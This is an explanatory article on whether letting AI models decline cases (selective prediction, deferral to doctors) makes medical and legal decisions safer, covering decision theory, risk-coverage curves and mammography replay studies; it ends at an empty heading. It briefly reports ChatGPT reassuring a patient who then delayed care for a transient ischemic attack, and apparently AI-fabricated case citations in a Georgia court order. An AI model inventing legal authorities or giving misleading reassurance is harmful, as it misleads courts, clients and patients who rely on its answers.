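# Does Letting AI Decline to Answer Make Medical and Legal Decisions Safer?

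## What it means for an AI system to decline a case

In selective prediction, an AI model answers some cases and declines the rest according to a rule, usually a minimum level of confidence. The declined cases usually go to a person, such as a doctor or a lawyer. The idea is older than modern AI. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a model built to give well-founded confidence levels, cites work from 1970 for the standard rule. Supporters now propose selective prediction as a safety measure for medicine and law, reasoning that a model does less damage if it declines the cases it is likely to get wrong.

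Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision in the days after a heart procedure. The doctor who had done the procedure told him that the symptom was a harmless after-effect, and that he should see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if it came back. When it did, he already suspected a stroke, but he asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure, hoping for an answer that would save him the trip. ChatGPT replied that it was possible and in most cases temporary, and advised him to inform his physician. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode, and then called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can precede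 a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting deficit. He might have gone to the hospital a day earlier if ChatGPT had declined to judge the symptom and told him to go to the emergency room.

In the legal case, from Georgia, a man obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only by publication, which courts allow when a spouse cannot be found. She had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains that judges in many state courts often leave such drafting to lawyers. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025), writing for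 the state's Court of Appeals, threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. That decision came on June 30, 2025, about thirteen months after the original order, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) dates to May 2024. The appeal court suspected generative AI but made no finding on where the cases came from. If a chatbot did supply them, a tool that instead reported finding no authority would have left the lawyer to search a real database or argue without authority.

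In either case, declining would have helped only if it led to something better than the AI's answer. The man with double vision would have been left with the advice of a doctor who had already called the symptom harmless.

### Ten patients

Take ten patients with a cough and a chest X-ray, and a model that has to say for each whether the patient has pneumonia. It attaches a confidence to every answer. The rule is that it answers at 80% confidence or above, and a doctor takes over the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

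| Patient | Model's confidence | Model's answer | Under the 80% rule | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | right | answers | |
| 2 | 96% | right | answers | |
| 3 | 95% | right | answers | |
| 4 | 93% | right | answers | |
| 5 | 91% | wrong | answers | |
| 6 | 88% | right | answers | |
| 7 | 84% | right | answers | |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | declines | right |
| 9 | 62% | right | declines | wrong |
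| 10 | 55% | wrong | declines | right |

The model makes an *abstention* each time it declines a case, whatever happens to the patient afterwards. Here the abstention is also a *deferral*, because a doctor takes over. The *fallback* is whoever or whatever decides a case after the model abstains. Here it is the doctor, but it can also be another model, or a patient left to work things out at home.

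*Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, here 70%, and the abstention rate is the other 30%. *Selective risk* is the error rate on the answered cases only. The model is wrong on one of those seven, or 14%, compared with 30% if it had answered all ten. *System error* is the error rate over all ten patients, including those the doctor decided. The model was wrong about patient 5 and the doctor about patient 9, so system error is 20%. It would be 10% if the doctor had been right about all three declined patients, and 40%, worse than the model alone, if the doctor had been wrong about all three. Selective risk would still be 14% in both cases because it excludes the doctor's decisions.

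*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On the seven patients it answers, the model's confidence averages 92% and it is right 86% of the time. Seven patients are too few for that gap to mean anything, but the same gap over seven thousand would mean that the model is overconfident, and a hospital that required 80% confidence would be accepting more mistakes than it thought. A model can also be well calibrated on its developers' patients and badly calibrated on a hospital's, which is why *GLiDE* ties what a confidence level means in practice to the population where the model is used.

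Besides using a threshold, developers can train a model to choose "I don't know" as one of its possible answers. A hospital can move a threshold at any time without changing the model, whereas a learned "I don't know" depends on the training examples. Some systems could sensibly use both, accepting the model's own "I don't know" and then declining any remaining answer below the threshold.

### Four policies under one name

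Researchers use "abstention" and "deferral" for at least four arrangements, which feel quite different to the person whose case it is.

One way for an AI system to decline a case is to hide an unreliable prediction from a professional, who makes the decision either way. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) uses "selective prediction" in this sense. In its experiment, clinicians treated every patient themselves and saw the message "the model defers to you" when the system withheld a prediction. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026), a separate "auditor" model suppresses the predictions. The patient sees the same doctor in either case and may never learn that a prediction was hidden.

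Passing a case to a person is easy to confuse with automating only the confident cases, because both divide the work between a model and people. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. In the first, an online platform that has been removing hate speech automatically starts to send a small part of its decisions to human moderators. A user with a doubtful post now gets a human decision, perhaps after a wait, and the platform should ask whether it does better than full automation. In the second, which is selective automation, a hospital whose doctors have been diagnosing every patient starts to let a model diagnose some of them. A patient with an apparently clear case no longer gets a doctor's decision, and if the model is confidently wrong, as with patient 5, no doctor is there to notice. The hospital should ask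 whether it does better than its doctors did alone. Selective automation is already being tried in practice. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites Utah's prescription-renewal pilot as part of a shift from AI that advises on prescriptions to AI that acts autonomously.

The remaining policy is to ask for more information. A model may withhold a diagnosis because the case needs a clinician or because one more test result would settle it, but a model that can only decide or abstain treats both cases the same way. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) therefore lets models diagnose, request one more item from the patient's record, or hand the case to a clinician. For the patient, asking means another question or test and a later answer, which may still come from the model. Sometimes "defer" only means waiting. In *DoC* (2026), a model follows a conversation between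 doctor and patient and outputs "defer" until it is ready to name a diagnosis. In one example, it correctly diagnosed a stroke or transient ischemic attack, but the clinician evaluating it gave only a neutral rating because the diagnosis came "too late".

### What counts as harm

An error rate counts all mistakes equally. A false negative misses a real condition and leaves the patient untreated, while a false positive reports a condition the patient doesn't have and leads to needless tests or treatment. Which is worse depends on the disease. In acute respiratory failure, the condition Jabbour and colleagues studied, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment. A system that removed two false positives and added one false negative would then lower the error rate but could still leave patients worse off.

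Delay can harm patients even when no one gives a wrong answer. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke*, which studied one Japanese hospital and did not involve AI, counted a diagnosis as late unless physicians made it and began treatment at the first contact. Of 408 patients, 49 (12.0%) had a late diagnosis, and 18 (4.4%) missed an effective treatment because of the delay. The deadlines for the treatments it considered range from 4.5 hours after onset for clot-dissolving drugs to 48 hours for aspirin. An abstention that delays a stroke patient's treatment by two hours can therefore do serious harm or almost none, depending on how long after onset the patient arrived.

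In law, the typical harm is that somebody relies on an authority that does not exist. The opposing side spends money exposing it, the court loses time, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. Watkins takes these points from an earlier federal decision, *Mata v. Avianca*. The client can also lose the whole case. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that a judge in a New York trademark case decided to enter default judgment against a company as punishment for its lawyer's repeated filing of false AI-generated citations.

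A lower error rate on the answered cases shows little about whether patients are better off overall. Suppose the hospital with the ten patients raises its threshold from 80% to 92%. The doctor now has to decide on six patients, including Patient 5, instead of three, and selective risk falls to zero. But whether the ten patients are better off depends on how those six fare. Yang and Wu partly address this by also reporting the model's correct diagnoses as a share of all cases. That share stays low for a model that answers very few cases, but it doesn't measure what the clinician does with the declined ones.

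Some harm also doesn't show up in a count of wrong answers. Felländer-Tsai, Loutfi and colleagues (2026), in *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare*, describe an elderly patient who fell and hurt a shoulder. An AI system found a fracture on the X-ray and the radiologist confirmed it, but neither reported that the joint was also dislocated. Doctors discovered the dislocation two weeks later, and the patient was left with a torn rotator cuff and severely reduced movement. A tally of the system's answers would probably score the fracture as correct. Making the system decline doubtful fractures would not have helped, because the problem was that it missed the dislocation, and perhaps that the radiologist looked less closely once there was already a finding.

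### The safety argument and the evidence that can test it

For declining to make decisions safer, three claims have to hold together:

- The model's errors are concentrated in the cases it declines.
- The fallback does better on those cases than the model would have done.
- Declining does not worsen decisions elsewhere.

Concentration is the easiest to check, because it requires only a model and a set of cases with known answers. Among the ten patients, the three declined cases include two of the model's three errors. Declining three patients at random would have caught 0.9 of an error on average, so the confidence levels carry some information here. They are not always informative. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) traces failures of selective prediction in intensive-care data to calibration that differs from one condition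 to another.

Testing the fallback requires knowing how well people do on the declined cases. A doctor who is right about 90% of all patients may be right about a much smaller share of those a model declines. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when an AI agent may work with limited supervision, and warns that the success of human review can change with the rule that selects the cases. The procedure can use either a measured success rate for the reviewers or an explicitly stated assumption. It can also calculate how good the reviewers would have to be for the system to reach its target.

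The claim about decisions on other cases is the hardest to test and the easiest to overlook. Doctors who know that the system hides its doubtful predictions may trust the remaining ones too much. They may also have less time for each declined scan as the number grows. The analysis by Palomba and colleagues assumes, as much causal analysis does, that the outcome of one case does not depend on whether the system declined another. That assumption is less reasonable when a doctor has sixty extra patients than when they have three.

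| Kind of evidence | Errors concentrated in declined cases? | Fallback better on them? | Decisions elsewhere no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | States the conditions | States the conditions | Usually assumes it |
| Test of a model on cases with known answers | Tests it | No | No |
| Replay of stored model and human decisions | Tests it | Tests it, if people would decide the same way after a handover | Assumes it |
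| Experiment with professionals | Only with a realistic rule for declining | Tests it, on the experiment's cases | Tests part of it |
| Records of a system in use | In part | In part | In part, often without a fair comparison |
| Randomized trial | Only as part of the combined effect | Only as part of the combined effect | Only as part of the combined effect |

Randomized trials provide the strongest evidence on harm because they can compare what happens to similar people with and without the system. But they test the arrangement as a package, so if patients do no better, the trial may not show which claim failed. Experiments with professionals come next, along with records of systems in use. Experiments control what people see but usually measure decisions rather than patient outcomes. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* studied emergency physicians looking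 for collapsed lungs on X-rays. It did not track admissions or deaths, and every AI output it showed was correct, so it could not show how physicians respond to a wrong one. An experiment may also assume that the AI's errors are concentrated in the cases it declines. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, to isolate how clinicians respond.

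Records of systems in use cover real patients and real workloads, but the cases a model declines differ from the ones it answers, so directly comparing the two groups is misleading. Palomba and colleagues suggest looking only at cases just above and just below the model's confidence threshold. These cases are nearly alike, but the model decides those above the threshold and a person decides those below it, so a jump in accuracy there estimates the effect of handing a case to a person. The estimate applies only near the threshold, not to the cases where the model is most or least confident.

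Replays rank lower. In a replay, a researcher takes cases that a model and a doctor have both already decided, applies a threshold, and counts how often each one's answer would have stood. Replays need few resources and can cover thousands of patients, but they assume that a doctor told of an abstention decides exactly as a doctor with no AI would. Chatrath and colleagues restrict replay to settings where the handover comes after the AI has finished its work and cannot alter it. Even in those settings, researchers still need to check whether being told of the abstention changes the doctor's decision. Tests of a model alone rank below replays because they leave out the fallback. A mathematical argument can establish what would have to be true for declining to reduce errors, but not that harm has fallen, because it includes no observations of patients or litigants.

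## When declining should reduce errors, in theory

The mathematics of declining to answer began with machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could either guess at a smudged character or reject it. Chow (1957) assigned weights to correct readings, rejections and each kind of error, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. Later work on abstention usually cites Chow's 1970 paper on the same problem, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*.

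### Chow's rule

Say that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs d, whatever the case. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, because that is the chance of being wrong. Declining costs d. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p is no more than d, which gives the rule:

answer if p ≥ 1 − d; otherwise decline

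The rule chooses the option with the lower expected loss in each case, so no other rule that uses the same probabilities can have a lower average loss.

The 80% threshold in the example of the ten patients corresponds to d = 0.2, so a hospital that adopts it treats five handovers as equal to one wrong diagnosis. If the model answers for all ten patients, its three errors give a total loss of 3. Under the 80% rule, one error and three handovers give a loss of 1.6. A threshold of 92% implies d = 0.08, or twelve and a half handovers to an error. A hospital that picks a round number for its threshold also sets this ratio, even if nobody has discussed it. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so answering is always better than declining if d is above 0.5.

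Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from how the abstention rate changes with the confidence threshold. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold from 90% to 88%, and the abstention rate falls from 30% to 25%. The newly answered cases all have a confidence between 88% and 90%, so about 11% of them should be wrong. That adds about 0.55 percentage points to the share of all patients who get a wrong answer from the model. Repeating this calculation for each step down in the threshold and adding the results gives the model's whole error rate, without anyone checking its diagnoses.

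All of this depends on the probabilities being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a model that is overconfident only when it predicts pneumonia needs a higher threshold for "pneumonia" than for "no pneumonia".

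### Unequal costs

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a false negative counts as a loss of 100, a false positive as 5 and a doctor's review as 1, and the doctor is always right. Let p now be the probability that the patient has the disease. The expected loss is 100p for clearing the patient, 5(1 − p) for flagging the patient as ill, and 1 for deferring to the doctor. Clearing has a lower expected loss than deferring when p is below 0.01, and flagging does when p is above 0.80. The system should defer everyone in between.

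These thresholds are very asymmetric. A patient with a 97% chance of being healthy is sent to a doctor for review, while one with an 81% chance of being ill is flagged without review. A rule that required 80% confidence for either answer would clear a patient with a 15% chance of disease, at an expected cost of 15, when a review would cost only 1.

If no doctor is available, the system has to either clear or flag each person. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, give the standard threshold for that choice, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. Here that is 5/105, so the system should flag anyone whose estimated risk is above 4.8%. As reviews cost more, the range of cases worth deferring narrows towards that threshold, and it disappears when a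 review costs about 4.8.

Doctors make mistakes too, so Singh and colleagues add the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the cost of deferring. This shifts the thresholds more than one might guess. The table assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong about ill and healthy patients.

| Reviewer's error rate | Clear below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 38% |
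| 10% | 1.7% | 24% |

If the reviewer is wrong one time in twenty, the system should flag a patient with a 40% chance of disease without asking for a review. A review might spare a healthy patient needless tests, but it might also clear an ill one, which is twenty times as bad as needless testing.

Singh and colleagues also derive the break-even cost of a review, which is the cost of the errors that deferring prevents divided by the number of cases deferred. If deferring 200 of 1,000 patients prevents two false negatives and 40 false positives, it saves 400, so deferring is worthwhile as long as each review costs less than 2. This formula assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss one ill patient among the 200, the saving drops to 300 and the break-even cost to 1.5.

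### The risk–coverage curve

Many developers don't assign penalties to wrong answers or to declining. Instead, they report how the error rate among answered cases (the selective risk) changes with the share of cases the model answers (the coverage). They sort the test cases by confidence and let the model answer only those above a high threshold. Then they lower the threshold step by step until the model answers every case, recording the selective risk each time. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

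For the ten patients, selective risk is zero at 40% coverage, 20% at 50%, 14% at 70%, 25% at 80% and 30% at full coverage. The curve is jagged because there are so few patients. With a perfect ranking, the three errors would have had the lowest confidence levels, and the curve would have stayed at zero up to 70% coverage. Confidence levels unrelated to whether the answers were correct would give, on average, a flat line at 30%.

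Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a pair of functions, one that classifies and one that outputs 1 to answer or 0 to decline. Coverage is the second function's average output. A developer can fix a target for selective risk and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk. Methods that cap the error rate take the first approach, though developers need to test whether the cap holds on real cases.

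The curve is useful because single scores can be badly misleading. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second. But the second answers 72% correctly, against 4.95% for the first, and it might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even declining at random lowers the share of questions answered wrongly. A fair comparison therefore requires equal coverage or must use the area under the whole curve, where smaller is better.

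Comparing at equal coverage also helps explain why training a model to say "I don't know" can work better than a threshold. Zhang and colleagues studied TruthRL, which trains a model by rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and scoring abstentions in between. At the same coverage, it had a lower selective risk than a threshold applied to the untrained model. But it was no better at choosing which questions to decline than a threshold on a strong confidence measure. The untrained model would have got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with about 85% for the threshold. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more right answers.

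None of these measures accounts for what happens after the model declines. The curve is the same whether the declined patients see a specialist within the hour or go home with no advice. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that selective classification, the framework behind the curve, assumes no expert is available to take the declined cases.

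### Adding the fallback

Including the fallback takes one line of arithmetic:

system error = coverage × model's error rate on answered cases + abstention rate × fallback's error rate on declined cases

Suppose a model would be wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients, or 8%, if it answered for all of them. It answers for 800 and is wrong about 32 of those, or 4%. It declines to answer for the other 200, and would have been wrong about 48 of them, or 24%. This is a good result by the standards of the risk–coverage curve, because declining a fifth of the cases halves the error rate among the answers given.

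If doctors are wrong about 20% of the patients the model declined, they add 40 errors to the model's 32, and system error is 7.2%. If they are wrong about 28%, they add 56, and system error is 8.8%, which is worse than if the model had never abstained. The break-even point is 24%, the model's error rate on those patients.

The doctors' overall record doesn't settle which side of 24% they fall on. Here are two hospitals that use this same model.

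| | Doctors' error on the 800 answered cases | Doctors' error on the 200 declined cases | Doctors alone, all cases | Model alone, all cases | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 7.5% | 20% | 10% | 8% | 7.2% |
| Hospital B | 0.5% | 28% | 6% | 8% | 8.8% |

Hospital B's system performs worse than Hospital A's, even though its doctors are better. These doctors make fewer errors overall than the model, but the doctors and model together make more errors than either would alone. Under the threshold, the model handles the easy patients, on whom these doctors almost never make errors, and the doctors handle the only patients on whom the model would have done better. This could plausibly happen where the hard cases are hard for everyone, for instance because the X-ray is blurred. It is less likely where the doctor can examine the patient or order another test.

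The system should therefore be compared with both the model alone and the doctors alone. It beats the model if the fallback makes fewer errors than the model on the declined cases, and it beats the doctors if the model makes fewer errors than they do on the answered cases. Evaluations of selective automation should focus on the answered cases. The formula can also measure costs by replacing each error rate with the average cost of errors per case and adding the cost of the reviews.

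### Learning to defer

With a plain threshold, the model declines the cases on which it is weak, whether or not the doctor is any stronger. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They proposed training the model to take the doctor's strengths into account, and called this learning to defer. It works roughly as follows:

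1. The developer collects past cases. Each record holds the information the model will see, the true diagnosis and the decision a doctor made. The doctor may have known things that the record leaves out.
2. The developer builds a model with two outputs, a diagnosis and a probability of passing the case to the doctor.
3. In training, each case that the model answers counts against the system if the model is wrong, and each case that it passes on counts against the system if the recorded doctor was wrong. Training adjusts both outputs to bring the total down. The doctor's decisions stay as they are.
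4. In use, the model passes on any case for which the second output is above 50%, and whoever is on duty decides it.

Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary abstention is a special case of deferral, in which the human does equally well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag show that the ideal general rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. This is Chow's rule with d, the penalty for abstaining, set in each case to the expert's chance of being wrong. A model that is 95% sure should still defer to a doctor who is right 99% of the time on such patients, and one that is 60% sure should answer if the doctor would be right only half the time.

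To learn this rule, they add "defer" to the list of possible diagnoses. Training rewards the model for putting more probability on the true diagnosis and, in cases the expert got right, on "defer" as well. They prove that this leads to the ideal rule if the model is flexible enough. A simpler method is to train one model on the diagnoses and another on the expert's mistakes, then compare their confidence. But the diagnosis model then uses some of its capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway. In artificial data with two groups of cases, one of which the expert judged almost perfectly, taking the expert into account during training made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average.

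This approach requires unusual data. The developer needs human decisions on cases where the correct answer is known, and enough of them to show where people go wrong as well as how often. Mozannar and Sontag tested what happens when such decisions are scarce, using 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Only 10,000 had human labels, so they used 5,000 of these to predict where people would go wrong on the 50,000 unlabeled by people, and kept the other 5,000 for testing. The system reached 96.3% accuracy while answering about half the images itself, compared with 95.2% for a typical human labeler. Comparing separate confidence levels instead gave 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

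In one study of chest X-rays, the researchers had no radiologists' decisions to train on, so they simulated a radiologist. In one version, this expert was always right when the image showed a medical device such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers, including a judge predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They flipped 30% of the judge's decisions about younger defendants, and the trained model deferred less often on that group. The best combinations did better than either the judge or a model alone, even though this judge was less accurate than the model. Such experiments show that the method can find a weakness researchers have built into a simulated expert, but not whether real doctors and judges have weaknesses regular enough to find.

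Combining two decision-makers can also increase unfairness. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert designed to be equally accurate on both groups of tweets. When the system chose between the model and the expert by comparing their confidence levels, the gap rose to 0.45.

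#### When the human is not the one in the data

A learned rule for deferring is tailored to the people whose decisions it was trained on. Suppose that half of a hospital's X-rays show a pacemaker, and that the radiologists in its records were right about 95% of those and 75% of the others. A model that is right about 85% of both kinds will learn to defer on the pacemaker cases and answer the rest, and the system will be right 90% of the time. If the doctor on duty is instead right about 75% of the X-rays with a pacemaker and 95% of those without, the model will still defer on the pacemaker cases, and accuracy will fall to 80%, below the 85% that the model or this doctor would achieve alone.

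Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people. They reason that people tend to err in similar ways, so a model trained on some people's decisions could work with other people. This seems reasonable for errors that come from the image itself, such as missing a barely visible fracture. It is less convincing for errors that come from a particular doctor's training or from fatigue during a night shift.

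In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) observe that standard methods assume a fixed pool of experts, whereas clinicians may be available only during their shifts and become less accurate when tired. Their system keeps updating its rule for answering or deferring while in use. For each case, it checks who is available, either answers or defers to one of them, and then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right. They prove that its average loss per case approaches that of the best single rule of the same type, chosen with hindsight. In general, the guarantee improves slowly, with about eight times as many cases needed to halve the gap it allows, but under a stricter condition about four times as many are enough.

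The method has two drawbacks for medicine. To learn about options it would not otherwise choose, the system must act at random in a small share of cases, which could mean announcing any of the diagnoses or consulting any of the experts. It also needs feedback on whether each decision was right, which in a hospital can take weeks or never arrive.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a system that chooses both an expert and a piece of information to buy for that expert, such as a set of relevant documents. An expert who is worse without help can then be the right choice if the information improves that person's decisions enough to cover its cost. But the experts are again fixed, and training requires each one's unaided decision on every record.

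### What the theory takes for granted

All these results require knowing how bad each outcome is. If a false negative in the earlier example is rated 20 instead of 100, the system can clear patients with up to a 5% chance of disease instead of 1%. In a screening program where most people have a 2% or 3% chance, this change determines whether most of them see a doctor. How bad an outcome is also varies between patients. With strokes, for example, the harm from waiting for a review depends on the time since onset. In law, an extra hour of a lawyer's research has a price, but nobody can easily say how many such hours a lost case is worth.

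They also need a fallback whose performance stays the same, or at least changes in ways the system can learn. In the example of the 1,000 patients, deferral was worthwhile because the doctors had a 20% error rate, but that rate is specific to those doctors and the patients they saw. It can change when new staff arrive or when a new threshold sends the doctors a different mix of cases.

The hardest assumption to check is that people decide a case the same way whether or not a machine has just declined it. In Madras and colleagues' equations, the human's decision depends on the case and whatever else the human knows about it, but not on whether the model declined it. Even Dang and colleagues, although they let experts get better or worse over time, fix those changes before the system makes its random choices. In their theory, a doctor can tire towards the end of a shift, but not because the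 system referred forty cases that afternoon. Real doctors might look harder at a declined case, or take the abstention itself as a sign of disease. If being handed the case raised the doctors' error rate on the 200 declined patients by only four percentage points, from 20% to 24%, the system would make exactly as many errors as the model alone.

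## Replays of stored medical cases

Most claims that deferral improves medical decisions rest on replays, which combine a model's answers with decisions that doctors made in the past. In a replay, no doctor receives a case after the model declines it. To estimate the combination's system error, researchers also need each case's eventual outcome, such as a biopsy result or a clear scan two years later.

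Breast cancer screening suits this design. Much of Europe uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus conference or a third reader settles disagreements. The archives therefore hold two human decisions for each exam, and later screening rounds and cancer registries show which women had cancer. Studies usually report *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom a reader flags, and *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom a reader clears.

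### Normal, uncertain and suspicious mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, replayed exams from the German national program, starting with 1,193,197 exams of 453,104 women taken at eight sites between 2007 and 2020. Six sites supplied the exams for training the model, setting the thresholds and running a first test, and no woman appeared in more than one of these sets. A second test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from the two sites not used in training. Cancer is much rarer than that in ordinary screening, so they weighted the results to match its actual frequency.

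The model gives each exam a score from 0 to 1. It treats exams below a lower threshold as normal and exams above an upper threshold as suspicious, and the radiologist's recorded decision stands for everything in between. In the main version, 97% of the cancers in the tuning data scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of the normal exams scored below the upper one.

| | Sensitivity, original six sites | Specificity, original six sites | Sensitivity, two new sites | Specificity, two new sites |
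|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 85.7% | 93.4% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.2% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Combination | 89.7% | 93.8% | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination was more accurate than either because the AI outperformed radiologists on the exams it was confident about. At the new sites, it correctly cleared 63% of all exams. If 60 of 10,000 women had a cancer that screening could find, these figures imply that one radiologist would flag about 52 of the 60 and 660 healthy women, while the combination would flag about 54 and 570 healthy women.

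Other thresholds give a different balance between sensitivity and specificity. One cleared 73.8% of exams and raised specificity by 2.5 percentage points, with sensitivity 0.4 points below the radiologist's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another raised sensitivity by 6.1 points but lowered specificity by 2.4.

The study compares the combination with one radiologist before the consensus conference, whereas German screening uses two. The data included only cancers that the screening program had found, so the program's sensitivity is 100% by definition, and the combination missed about a tenth of those cancers. A second reader could still catch them. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system, which would save more than half of all reading, though they say this needs more research. But both readers would then depend on the same scores. About 3% of the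 cancers in the tuning data fell below the lower threshold, and if the model cleared such exams for both readers, nobody would look at them.

### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a Google system that uses a simple form of learning to defer. It works on top of an existing diagnostic model without changing it. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score. The developer chooses how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity, and CoDoC then defers to clinicians at the scores where they have the advantage. Because CoDoC decides when to defer using only the score, it treats two patients with the same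 score alike, even if clinicians are good at one kind of case and poor at the other.

Cancers are rare, so a small set of past cases may contain only a handful near any given score, and many thresholds will fit them equally well. CoDoC deals with this by smoothing its estimates, so that each case also counts towards neighboring scores. When data were scarce, smoothing did better on new cases than directly searching for the best thresholds, the approach Leibig and colleagues used. With plenty of data, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

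The main test replayed the exams of 25,856 women from two English screening centers, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Compared with double reading and arbitration, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives while finding as many cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%, from 2.1 readings per exam to 0.7. The specificities in the preprint, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a drop in false positives closer to 20%, so the 25% figure may come from a slightly different setting.

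CoDoC can also defer to a single radiologist. The preprint describes this version as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was 0.4 points higher than double reading's, or about 100 fewer false positives. But its sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6%, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The preprint's statistical tests count a sensitivity as "non-inferior" if it is less than five points lower. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false positive, as in the earlier example, the additional missed cancers outweigh the avoided false positives unless the saved reading time is worth a great deal.

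Dvijotham and colleagues also tested whether CoDoC works for readers whose decisions it did not learn from. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every such reader in the English test data. This eases the concern that its rules are tailored to particular doctors, at least when the new doctors work in the same screening program. In a US dataset, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity as the radiologists and halved the number of readings, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

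The tuberculosis results are less favorable. They come from 23,954 people who had both a chest X-ray and a laboratory test at three centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had judged from the X-rays who needed the laboratory test. Deferring some cases to a radiologist reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the AI alone for three of the systems, but brought no gain for the two most accurate ones.

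To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer, and trained it on the same cases they would test it on. Even with this unfair advantage, it did hardly any better than the AI alone. The radiologists were less accurate overall than all five systems, and for the best two there was no range of scores in which deferring to the radiologists helped much. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

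Google described CoDoC as "purely theoretical" when it announced the work. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that the team used only historical data and did no research in real clinical settings. No published study appears to have used CoDoC on patients since. Google's more recent work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tests a different arrangement, in which AI replaces one of the two readers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report part of this work in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran an AI system on 9,266 new exams in London, but its output did not affect anyone's care and the system did not defer.

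### Simulated and live results

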